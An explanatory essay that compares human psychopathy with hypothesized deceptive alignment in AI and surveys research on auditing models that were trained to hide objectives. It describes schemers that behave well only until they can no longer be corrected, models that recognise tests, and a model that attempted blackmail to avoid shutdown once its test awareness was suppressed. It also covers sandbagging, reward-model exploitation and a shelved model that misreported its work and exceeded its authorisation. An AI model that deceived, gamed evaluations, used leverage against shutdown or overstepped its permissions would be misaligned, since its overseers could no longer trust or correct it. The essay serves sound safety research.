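Harold Shipman seems to have stopped killing for a time when he learned that people were talking. Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers worry that a system might behave well for a similar reason while its developers could still correct it, then pursue a different aim. They call this hypothesized case deceptive alignment. News headlines have made a cruder comparison by calling AI systems psychopaths.

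The comparison depends on how developers make these systems. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. They score its answers on a task and change the numbers slightly so that it would have scored better. After millions of changes the network performs well, but the developers usually know little about how it does so. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared this to hiring and training an employee. One employee may work hard because they believe in the company and another for the money, and two networks with different aims could likewise earn the same scores. An "aim" here is the outcome that a system's choices work toward, and doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

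### How deceptive alignment would work

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They separate the base objective, which is what training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which is what the trained system itself pursues. As an example of a mismatch, they note that natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people mostly care about food, friends and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler and has nearly the same result.

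A system is deceptively aligned if it has an aim of its own, has learned what training rewards, and earns the reward only to stop the developers from changing its aim. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five trips, and the developers can change its aim only after the first two. If it ever goes to B during those two, they change it so that it always goes to A.

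| Strategy | Two training trips | Three later trips | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

A robot that has all this information does better by its own standard if it behaves perfectly in training. This requires three conditions. The robot's aim must extend beyond the current trip, or it has no reason to protect that aim. It must have some model of what training rewards. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it would never get to pursue its own aim. The paper notes that these conditions may be possible without being likely.

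The paper also distinguishes two ways a system can take in the base objective. Training may build the objective into the system's aims, or the system may merely learn it as a fact about the world. The surgeon who follows every rule without caring about her patients has learned the aims of medicine in the second way.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In Cotra's version of the problem, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's interests. Some are sycophants, who want to please the child now, whatever happens later. Others are schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. The child has to choose using only interviews and work trials, without résumés or references.

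A schemer can pass any test the child is likely to devise. If the child asks for a five-year plan, the schemer gives one that sounds good. If the child looks for someone who would decide as he does, the schemer copies his decisions. A trial period with real authority doesn't help, because a schemer will run the company well until the job is permanent. A PCL-R rater would check the applicant's file, but the child has no file to check.

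Cotra also describes how training might produce a schemer without anyone intending it. In her example, developers train a system to design medicines. Early on, understanding chemistry and physics nearly always improves the designs, so the system acquires the aim of understanding them. Later it learns that it is an AI in training and that its developers want medicines. It then designs medicines as well as it can so that further training won't change that aim. Once nobody can correct it, it turns to building particle colliders to learn more physics.

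Sycophantic models are a different danger, because they never stop seeking approval and may falsify results to get it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that existing models try to appear successful on tasks that are hard to check, probably because the grading in training rewards appearances. It adds that training models to have a good character has not solved the problem. This fault resembles sycophancy more than scheming. The human counterpart of a sycophantic model is a person who wants to be liked, who need not be callous.

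### The analogy as an argument

The comparison with psychopathy can be set out in three steps.

1. An agent can learn which conduct others approve of without caring about what makes that conduct good.
2. Someone who rewards only outward conduct will reward this agent as much as one that does care.
3. Good conduct in front of whoever gives the rewards is therefore weak evidence of good aims.

Research on people supports the first step well. The detainees in Texas sounded much more caring once they had a ten-minute break and a reason to sound that way. Nerantzi's *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (2025) quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath, on emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". It also cites studies in which psychopathic people knew that harming someone and breaking a social convention, for example by talking in class,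 were both against the rules, but did not distinguish between them.

The second step holds only as long as the uncaring agent never misbehaves. Suppose one AI system in ten has a hidden aim, systems with good aims never misbehave, and developers test one system 50 times independently and see no misconduct. The table shows how likely that system still is to have a hidden aim.

| Chance that a system with a hidden aim slips in one test | Chance of a hidden aim after 50 clean tests |
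|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 0.8% |

Good conduct provides no evidence in the first row and quite strong evidence in the last. The conclusion in step 3 therefore depends on how often a particular kind of agent gives itself away, which the argument doesn't establish. The human evidence also can't supply the starting figure of one in ten, because the base rate of psychopathy depends on human genes and upbringing. Human cases show that an intelligent agent can behave well without caring, but not how often training a neural network would produce one.

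Nerantzi makes a narrower comparison. She argues that AI agents and successful, unimpulsive psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and can choose effective means to their ends. She also notes that psychopaths are conscious human beings, whereas there isn't enough evidence that AI is conscious or can feel, and that AI agents generally pursue goals that others gave them. The shared traits are enough for her question of whether an agent without moral emotions can be morally or criminally responsible, but not for an analogy with deceptive alignment, because a chess program has the same traits and no hidden aim.

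### Byrnes on ruthlessness by default

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a much stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). Unless someone invents new techniques, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its aims, without caring whether anyone lives or dies.

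He argues that a system that founds companies or invents new sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random, and he sees only two explanations that hold up in practice for how it finds the rare actions that work. One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, produces agents of this kind. They take any route that scores well, including routes their programmers would hate. A rule that lying is bad turns into a rule that "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution made most humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for a machine.

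The other explanation is imitation. Current language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Byrnes thinks nearly all their abilities come from this stage, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. He doesn't expect this protection to last. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the answers, and he thinks a machine could do the same only by learning from results, with each round diluting what it had absorbed from people.

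Several commenters on Byrnes's post disputed the choice between two explanations. One pointed out that developers already use increasing amounts of reinforcement learning to train language models. Another argued that developers could keep training a system's character while it learned, and that the system might interpret new experience in light of its existing values, as people do. Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some standard of success to keep it on track, and that the system would end up ruthlessly pursuing this standard.

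His argument is strongest on what pure reward for results produces. He would predict the behavior Redwood Research describes from reinforcement with imperfect grading. That behavior also suggests that imitation gives less protection than he thinks, since these models began as imitators of people. His claim that no third kind of learning exists is weaker. He supports it mainly by saying that nobody has found one that works, and the commenter's example of people learning from surprising observations isn't obviously imitation or reinforcement.

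Others worry about future systems without believing that ruthlessness is the default. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is quite positive about current models but notes that alignment would be easy only if the problem were limited to misconduct that developers could readily detect and train away. A hidden aim is harder to deal with because it produces no misconduct to detect.

### Turner and Pope on learned care

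Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from human beings. In *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts, they argue that people's values grow out of reinforcement and are not built in. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Repeated many times, this creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends.

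Turner and Pope's argument for optimism starts from the claim that genes cannot specify a concept such as "friend" or "fairness", because each brain learns its own concepts and stores them in its own way. Genes can set up only a learning process and some fairly simple rewards, yet most people come to care about others, and some care about animals far weaker than themselves. Humans are also the only known example of a general intelligence that develops values compatible with human ones. They conclude that researchers should study how this happens before assuming it cannot happen in a machine.

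The frequency of care among people supports them. The psychologist Abigail Marsh told Yascha Mounk in an interview that empathy follows roughly a bell curve, with most people well toward the high end. She has worked with people who say they have never felt anything like remorse or compassion, but they are a very small group.

However, the smile is rewarding only because the person's brain already responds to it. Byrnes would count that response among the social instincts that AI lacks. Turner and Pope can answer that developers choose an AI system's rewards and could reward cooperation and concern. But it would still be unclear what those rewards reinforce. If parents praise a boy for apologizing to his sister, the praise may strengthen his concern for her or only his habit of apologizing when a parent is in the room. In most children it seems to do both. Both sides agree that reward can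 shape values but disagree about whether anyone knows which rewards produce care.

People also learn to care about others while living among people of roughly equal power. Someone who could always get his way by destroying his opponents might learn much less concern for them, and developers may one day train systems that are far more powerful than their users.

### Building in regard for others

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong drew on Drayton and colleagues' finding that psychopathic prisoners take other people's perspectives less automatically. As a remedy, it proposed that developers train a system to predict how its actions affect people, make it use those predictions in its decisions, and leave it no way to switch them off.

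Byrnes replied under the post that psychopathic people may not have anything broken in them, just as nobody would say that someone who doesn't enjoy scary movies has a deficit. Most people may get into the habit of imagining other minds because it feels good, while psychopathic people don't, because they get little out of it. The lasting difference would then be in what they find rewarding, and their weak perspective-taking would be a result of that.

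Byrnes's account fits the trait view of psychopathy. If he is right, predicting other people's feelings is the less important half of the remedy. A schemer needs to predict feelings very well, and a system that did so constantly would be better at concealment. The proposal would work only if the system also gave weight to people's welfare in its decisions, and the post doesn't explain how to ensure this.

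### Whether the trait comes before the training

Callousness is partly inherited and often appears in childhood. Parents and teachers then teach manners to a child who is already callous. A neural network has no aim before training, so training would have to create the stray aim and then fail to remove it. Cotra's example of an AI that designs medicines shows how this might happen, but psychopathy offers no example of it. On this point, the human case doesn't make AI concealment look more or less likely.

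Language models complicate this a little, because they learn to imitate human writing, including that of liars and murderers, before developers reward them for good conduct. A model could therefore start its later training already able to imitate a callous character, although Byrnes expects the ordinary decency of most writers to dominate.

### Whether there is a plan to conceal

Deceptive alignment requires an AI to knowingly hide its real goals. Shipman and Savile both seem to have knowingly managed how they appeared to others in a similar way. But psychopathy doesn't require a plan to deceive, either in Cleckley's account, where the psychopath convincingly appears normal, or in the view that psychopathy is a set of personality traits. People often mistake psychopathy without such a plan for deliberate concealment.

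The same mistake is possible with AI. A system may produce sympathetic sentences because such sentences usually come next in human writing, or because they earn approval, even if it has no further aim to protect. The human evidence therefore makes planned deception a less likely explanation for any particular case of good manners without care. It is less reassuring about harm, since a system with no plan can still act badly in situations its training did not cover.

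### Impulsiveness that gives people away

Many callous people give themselves away because callousness tends to come with poor self-control. Anyone who reasoned directly from them would expect a deceptive AI to give itself away early too. The robot on the grid shows why that expectation may be wrong.

Suppose the robot counts each trip as worth only 65 percent of the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1. Waiting through two training trips is worth 0.65² + 0.65³ + 0.65⁴, or 0.88, so the robot goes to B on the first trip and reveals its goal. If it values each trip at more than about 68 percent of the one before, it waits. With ten training trips instead of two, that figure would need to be about 90 percent. Deception over a long training period therefore requires a patient agent.

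In people, a lack of feeling and impatience may share a cause. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumor and surgery, and also took irrational risks and could not wait for rewards. He wasn't a psychopath, but his case suggests that human planning depends on emotion. We have no reason to expect the same link in a neural network. Developers who reward a system for finishing long projects are rewarding something like patience, whatever else the system pursues. The callous, disciplined surgeon is a better model for such a system than Cleckley's patients, which makes concealment seem more likely.

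Another argument for optimism is that even disciplined people who lack good motives show subtle signs of it, because humans evolved alongside judges about as clever as themselves. The experiments with strangers offer little support for this, since individual viewers did only slightly better than chance. A system more capable than its judges would find it even easier to hide its lack of good motives.

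### Training that changes the agent itself

Praise and punishment affect a person's motives only indirectly. A man in a treatment program can learn what the therapist likes to hear while keeping his real attitudes hidden. Training a neural network directly changes the parameters that produce both its behavior and its aims, so when an unintended aim leads to a worse answer, training tends to weaken that aim. In this respect, the analogy with psychopaths makes concealment look more likely in AI than it is.

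The likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on when a system learns what training rewards. If it learns this only after training has corrected its aims, it has nothing left to hide. If it learns this while it still has an unintended aim, it may start to behave perfectly, which gives the developers no errors to correct. Hubinger and colleagues expect systems to learn simple substitutes for the base objective first, which leaves a period when this could happen.

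They also consider training a system in a very wide range of situations, chosen so that every unintended aim leads to a visible mistake somewhere. This becomes exponentially harder as the aim the developers want becomes more complex. But a deceptive system has to take an extra step each time, working out how to look good in order to get what it wants. If that step takes time or causes mistakes, training may favor a system that has the intended aim.

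### Copying and replaying

Developers can rerun a situation with one detail changed to see whether an AI system still tells the truth, which nobody can do with a person. They can also test thousands of copies in slightly different situations, and start again with a copy that has no memory of the earlier tests. If a system slips in one of every 1,000 situations on average, 50 independent trials have about a 5 percent chance of catching it, while 5,000 have a 99 percent chance. The long careers of men like Jimmy Savile therefore make lasting concealment seem more likely for AI than it should.

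The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well in all 5,000, just as strangers watching the same clip tend to share a mistaken impression. Copying makes a missed aim more dangerous, because thousands of copies would share it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which many such systems fail together, perhaps during a war or natural disaster, and people cannot recover. The balance that may keep human cheats rare would not limit the number of copies, since developers decide how many to run.

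### What is at stake for the agent

A fraudster who confesses may lose his job, his friends and his freedom, so he has obvious reasons to hide. An AI system has none of these to lose. In deceptive alignment, it hides its aim because developers might change it, but it has reason to do so only if the aim concerns what happens after the change. Cotra reports that optimists expect advanced systems to act more like tools or from habit, or to have aims limited to the task at hand, while pessimists think that long-term aims are a natural way to do well on complicated tasks. Because every person has a future to protect, evidence about psychopaths cannot show whether an AI system would have a motive to conceal its aims.

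If a system did have such a motive, it would have more to gain than a person from waiting to act on it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. The surgeon's license, colleagues and reputation give her a reason to keep the rules until she retires, whereas a system that expected nobody to be able to correct it after its release would have a reason to keep them only until then.

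## Experiments on AI models with a known hidden disposition

Psychologists who study people like the callous surgeon have only estimates, such as PCL-R scores, questionnaires and friends' reports, and nothing more certain to consult when these disagree. AI researchers can create the disposition themselves by training a language model to have a particular hidden tendency. They then give the model to colleagues who don't know what the tendency is and see which methods find it. They call such models "model organisms", a term from biology for species such as fruit flies that scientists study in place of others.

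### A model trained to please its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chatbot developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, because it can grade far more answers than people could. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can exploit. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

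Researchers trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also began to exploit others without ever having been rewarded for it. This suggests that the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models, because separately rewarded habits would probably not have spread to the other biases. The researchers then trained the model to hide this aim.

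Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could inspect its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often label. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. It was in a similar position to a PCL-R rater who has an interview but no file, although one failure is weak evidence that conversation can never be enough.

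Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier copy of itself, which nobody can do with a person. *Diff Mining* (2026) did this with a public reconstruction of Marks's model, looking for words that its training had made more likely. It easily found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate". The method requires the earlier copy, which an auditor outside the company may not have.

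### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Marks and colleagues tested only one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattering the user, show in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings.

They trained each behavior into models in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, or 40,000 fictional documents reporting that the model had shown the behavior in tests. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. The 14 behaviors, two ways of training them and two ways of discouraging confession give the 56 models.

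An AI system investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could offer ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

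The way the researchers had trained a model affected the investigator's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but in only 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the first group, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the second.

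One planted behavior resembles good conduct aimed at a particular audience. The model gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely noticed this, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked there. The investigator followed this lead and found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

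In other cases the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The medical adviser who reviewed the records of Shipman's patients made a similar mistake.

Every model in this benchmark had a hidden disposition, so the success rates do not show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. Such errors may be common, since the honesty adjustment often led models to admit to faults they did not have. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in a blind test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They judged only one of the five correctly and accused all three harmless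 models. If most models in use are harmless, auditors with that error rate would mostly accuse harmless ones, just as the judge who looked for ten psychopaths among 1,000 people mostly flagged ordinary people.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given language models the questionnaires that psychologists give people. Salecha and colleagues (2024) used the Big Five, which measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and varied how many questions a model saw at once. Seeing more questions gives a model more evidence that it is taking a personality test. When GPT-4 saw more questions, its answers moved toward the socially desirable end by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. This shift was larger than that of the men in the Texas jail when researchers told them to look caring.

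The models had no such instruction and no prison sentence to avoid. Developers train chatbots on human approval, so one would expect an agreeable profile even from a system with no hidden aim. *The Personality Trap* (2026), which reviews this work, suggests that in models the questionnaires partly measure this pull toward desirable answers rather than a stable trait. It also cites researchers who reject self-report tests for language models altogether.

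Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether a better questionnaire would help. They wrote 50 fictional personalities with known Big Five scores and had nine models answer as each one, first honestly and then so as to make the best possible impression. For each trait they calculated

size of the faking effect = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes.

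Faking was consistently large in the usual format, where respondents rate one statement at a time. Okada and colleagues then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable and asked which was more accurate. A respondent who wants to look good gains little by choosing one over the other. This format reduced faking substantially, and the scores still mostly matched the assigned personalities.

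The same idea might make the openly worded questions in psychopathy scales harder to fake. But the known disposition in this experiment was a role described in the model's instructions. The study shows that the paired format recovers such a role better when the model is under pressure to look good, not that it would reveal a disposition acquired in training. Okada and colleagues treat the scores as response tendencies, not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions.

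### Whether a planted liar is lying

Another approach is to ask a model a direct question and test whether the answer is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney et al. examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

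Clinicians had the same difficulty with the mask, since a person who is merely fluent and a person who knows they are acting can say the same words. Cooney and colleagues had an advantage over Cleckley, because some recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They made 13 model organisms whose reasoning shows the hidden belief. One model had learned that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form. When asked whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that she was female and that it should deny knowing this, then did so.

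Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and measured each by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it detects and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors use the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words. These three scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth detector uses the model's written reasoning and still scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

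A model's reports about itself may also be unreliable, as Cooney and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers have most often used to make model organisms. They concluded that current detectors may help as one tool among several but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Models that detect a test

Testing is unreliable if the subject can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI reported evidence of this in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert misconduct before acting. In test scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced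 it. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognized they were being tested.

A model can also detect a test without mentioning it in its output. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to look for this in a network's internal activity. They used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, its internal activity was linked to words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also to "fake" and "fictional".

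The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the internal patterns linked to words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent).

An evaluator who saw no blackmail in 180 independent runs could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7 percent. Without test awareness, the rate was about four times that limit. More runs of the same test would not have revealed the difference, because the model would have recognized the test every time. But in most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good conduct did not depend entirely on noticing the test. Removing internal patterns may also have affected the model's judgment in ways unrelated to tests.

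### Internal measures

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure particular traits in a model. They had a model answer the same questions as an evil character and as a good one, averaged its internal activity in each case, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the trait. They found similar directions for flattery and for making up facts. When further training made a model more evil in its answers, its activity had usually moved along the evil direction by a corresponding amount. This link is much closer than any between psychopathy and skin conductance, but researchers have to name a trait before they can measure it this way.

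The method that Gurnee and colleagues used, the Jacobian lens, doesn't require a named trait. It produces a ranked list of words that the network's current activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. The scores come from

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the list of numbers representing the activity partway through the network. *J* describes how small changes in those numbers alter the network's final stage, averaged over a thousand texts, and *W* converts the final stage into a score for each word. The averaging matters because it picks out what the network is generally ready to say and not what it happens to say next. (The full method also rescales the numbers before applying *W* and turns the scores into probabilities.)

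Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on two AI models with known hidden dispositions. The first was Marks's model, or a close relative of it, which aimed to please reward models. Just before it answered ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer a routine request for code that checks credit card numbers, the lens's top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", although nothing in its answer looked suspicious.

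These results are promising, but the experiments were easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what each model was hiding and therefore which words to count. An auditor might not notice "reward" and "bias" in a list of 25 words that were mostly about being an AI assistant. The words may also partly reflect the subject of the training documents. In the cheating model, the words about deception were already present after training on documents about cheating, before the model had received any reward for cheating.

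The lens also has limitations that its inventors describe. It can identify only ideas that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss a plan without a short name. Well-practiced behavior can also bypass the part of the network's activity that the lens reads. The human equivalent would be a callous habit so automatic that it involves no thought of deceiving anyone, as in Cleckley's account.

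### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the disposition they later looked for, but Jan Betley and colleagues produced one they had not trained for directly. In work first published in 2025 and later in *Nature*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the user needed flawed code for a security class, although the code was the same.

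The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of internal directions that existed before the narrow training and accounted for the broad misalignment. Blocking those directions during training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model made it misaligned without further training. This supports the idea that a model can already imitate a callous character because it learned from human writing, and that further training can bring out that character.

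The effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied between questions and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted which questions it would later answer badly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples had seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes but its cause as contested. Differences in the data used may explain some of the disagreement between these last two papers about robustness.

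The cheating model that Gurnee and colleagues examined is a more realistic case. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on the kind of coding tasks that Anthropic uses for real models. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. Further training for good conduct made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks by itself. Judging it by its conversations would have been the same mistake that Canadian prison staff could make when they judged a man by how well he did in group sessions.

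### What a planted disposition leaves open

These experiments show how well auditors can find a planted disposition, but not how often ordinary training produces one. They therefore don't provide the starting estimate of the share of systems with hidden aims that the previous section's argument about clean tests needed. Betley's and MacDiarmid's results come closer because they show that a narrow fault can lead to broader misconduct, but in both cases researchers introduced the fault deliberately.

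Models with a planted disposition also differ in why they conceal it. Most do so because researchers trained them to, often in a separate step after many of them had freely confessed. In deceptive alignment, the system would hide its aim because doing so helped achieve it. An auditor who can get past a trained refusal to confess may do worse against a system that adapts to the audit, and perhaps better against one that has to work out its deception in written reasoning each time.

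Planting a hidden disposition in a model also changes the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scored 100 percent, these models scored 85.7 percent on general conversation and 46.7 percent on how natural their reasoning looked. Teaching models the same rules by another method restored much of the lost quality. Where general ability improved most, one tool for reading internal activity also became better at recovering the rule. A tool may therefore fail on a model whose general abilities were degraded by training but work on one whose abilities are intact. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, stating in its subtitle that such results depend strongly on how the model was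 trained.

It is hard to say whether planted dispositions are easier or harder to find than unplanned ones. Narrow training leaves a small, readable trace in a network, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make their models easier to audit than systems whose bad tendencies developed more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to deceive may instead be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviors would help with naturally occurring ones.

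### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, tests at OpenAI found faults in its GPT-6.1 Astra model that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody had planted. On September 28, the company said it had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, did not accurately report what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

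Testers can check an AI system's account of its work against a record of its actions, just as a PCL-R rater checks a prisoner's story against his file. The misconduct OpenAI described was visible in tests, so the case shows that a company can find such faults before release and act on them. But it is weak evidence about models that behave well whenever they detect a test, because such a model would have passed.

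The public evidence is limited. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them. The news reports give no rates and rely mostly on OpenAI's description of its own tests.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. This persistence may be related to its overstepping, since a system that keeps going past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. In that case, the overstepping would be a side effect of persistence, with no hidden aim behind it. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation and plans to investigate what caused the decline.
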